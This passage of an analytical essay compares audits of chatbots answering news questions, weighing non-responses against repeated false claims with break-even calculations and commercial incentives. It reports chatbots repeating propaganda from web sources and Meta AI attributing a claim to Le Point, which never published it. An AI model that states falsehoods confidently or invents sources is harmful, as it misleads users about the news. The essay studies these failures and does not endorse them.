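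The next table adds two months between those dates, June from NewsGuard (2025) and July from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The two audits covered eleven chatbots.

| Audit | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer | Debunked the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

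Between the two Augusts, non-responses disappeared and the share of false claims nearly doubled, rising by 17 points. But the share of debunked claims also rose, by 14 points. NewsGuard (2025) acknowledges in its press release that the overall failure rate, which counts a non-response as a failure, fell from 49% to 35%.

Whether users were better off depends on the error penalty. If a debunk earns 1 point and a non-response earns 0, the two years are equal when

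51 − 18L = 65 − 35L

which gives L ≈ 0.82. The 2025 chatbots did better if repeating a falsehood costs less than about four-fifths of what a debunk is worth, and worse if it costs more.

It is harder to tell whether answering more caused the extra false claims. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that developers both made chatbots respond to more prompts and gave them web access that year. NewsGuard links both changes to the increase, saying the chatbots now find propaganda sites and treat them as credible. By Bang and colleagues' definition, a chatbot that faithfully repeats a false web page is making a factual error, not hallucinating.

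The results for individual chatbots also show that declining less can't be the whole explanation. According to The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information*, Perplexity debunked every claim in August 2024 and repeated 47% of them a year later. Perplexity already answered every prompt in 2024, so this increase can't have come from declining less. In August 2025 all ten chatbots answered everything, but their false-claim rates ranged from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's Pi. Each of these figures comes from only 30 prompts.

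The rate of false claims also varies by month. False claims and non-responses both fell from June to July 2025. From July to August, false claims rose by 15 percentage points, at most 5 of which can have come from prompts that chatbots would previously have left unanswered. NewsGuard suggested that July's rate was low because there was less breaking news. By January 2026 the rate was a little over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

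Some non-responses may also have been safety refusals. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* describes one of its three imagined users as a foreign actor who wants to produce propaganda. A chatbot that refused this user's request in 2024 might still have been able to identify the claim as false.

### Audits that point the other way

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, also found very few refusals. ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity refused 17 of 3,113 questions about the news, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC study. Journalists from 22 broadcasters judged the answers to a shared set of questions. They found a significant problem in 45% of responses, most often with sources, and significant accuracy problems in 20%.

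A model can have the right information and still not use it. Asked in May 2025 who the pope was, Copilot named Francis as the current pope and then gave the date of his death.

The EBU report cites NewsGuard's figures and states that inaccuracy rises when assistants try to answer every question. But between the BBC's two rounds of testing, refusals fell from 13 to 1, and the share of answers with significant accuracy problems also fell, from 31% to 25%. Gemini made 12 of the 13 earlier refusals, and its rate of accuracy problems fell the most, from 46% to 25%. Thirteen refusals are too few to affect these rates much, and the BBC also changed from paid to free versions of three assistants. Still, the results show that an assistant can refuse less and become more accurate as its model and search improve.

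In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions about Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda to six chatbots with web access. The chatbots debunked the false claims about three-quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). They failed less often than ordinary searches, which counted as failures when the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood.

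NPR also examined the AI summaries that appear above search results. Google showed a summary for all but three questions, and most of its summaries debunked the claim. Bing showed one for fewer than half of the questions, and most of its summaries failed. DuckDuckGo was between the two on both measures. So the search engine that answered most often was also the most reliable. This is weak evidence for any general rule, because it covers only three products and there is no way of knowing why a summary didn't appear.

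Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use. This is a fair criticism of all these audits of false claims, which deliberately choose subjects where falsehoods are circulating. They can show that a problem exists, but not how often ordinary users encounter it.

### The commercial cost of saying "I don't know"

A company whose assistant often declines questions may lose users to one that always answers. Even organisations that criticise chatbots for false answers treat non-responses as a defect. NewsGuard writes that developers want to answer questions about the news accurately rather than settle for "an incomplete product", and it told readers of its 2025 audit that refusing had "left users in the dark". The EBU and BBC's toolkit for developers lists "Refusal to answer legitimate news questions" among the faults to fix.

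These opinions about what users need don't establish that users would leave. A developer could test that by giving one group of users a cautious version of an assistant and a similar group a bold version of the same assistant, then comparing how many return.

The company and its users may also prefer different assistants. Users see at once that an assistant has declined, but they may never discover that an answer was false. Suppose a false answer does a user three times as much harm as a right one does good, and users notice one false answer in four. If only the errors users notice hurt the company, its effective penalty is 0.75 rather than 3. The break-even penalty from NewsGuard's figures is 0.82, so the company would prefer the chatbots of 2025, while users would prefer those of 2024.

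Errors that people notice can damage trust. In a BBC survey cited in the EBU report, 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors. But just over a third of UK adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately, which suggests that many people either don't encounter errors or don't notice them. These survey answers don't measure whether people stop using an assistant.

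The commercial objection also depends on how often an assistant would have to decline. Few customers would tolerate an assistant that declined as often as GPT-5-mini did on SimpleQA, but the questions on that test are unusually hard and the model couldn't search. In OpenAI's sample of real ChatGPT use, gpt-5-thinking made major incorrect claims in far fewer responses than o3 did, and it made almost as many correct claims. A company can therefore greatly reduce errors without making its assistant noticeably less informative.

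An assistant can also answer and add a warning, but the warning only helps if users see it. When NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, it attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The warning that Meta AI couldn't find official confirmation came in the sixth paragraph of the answer.
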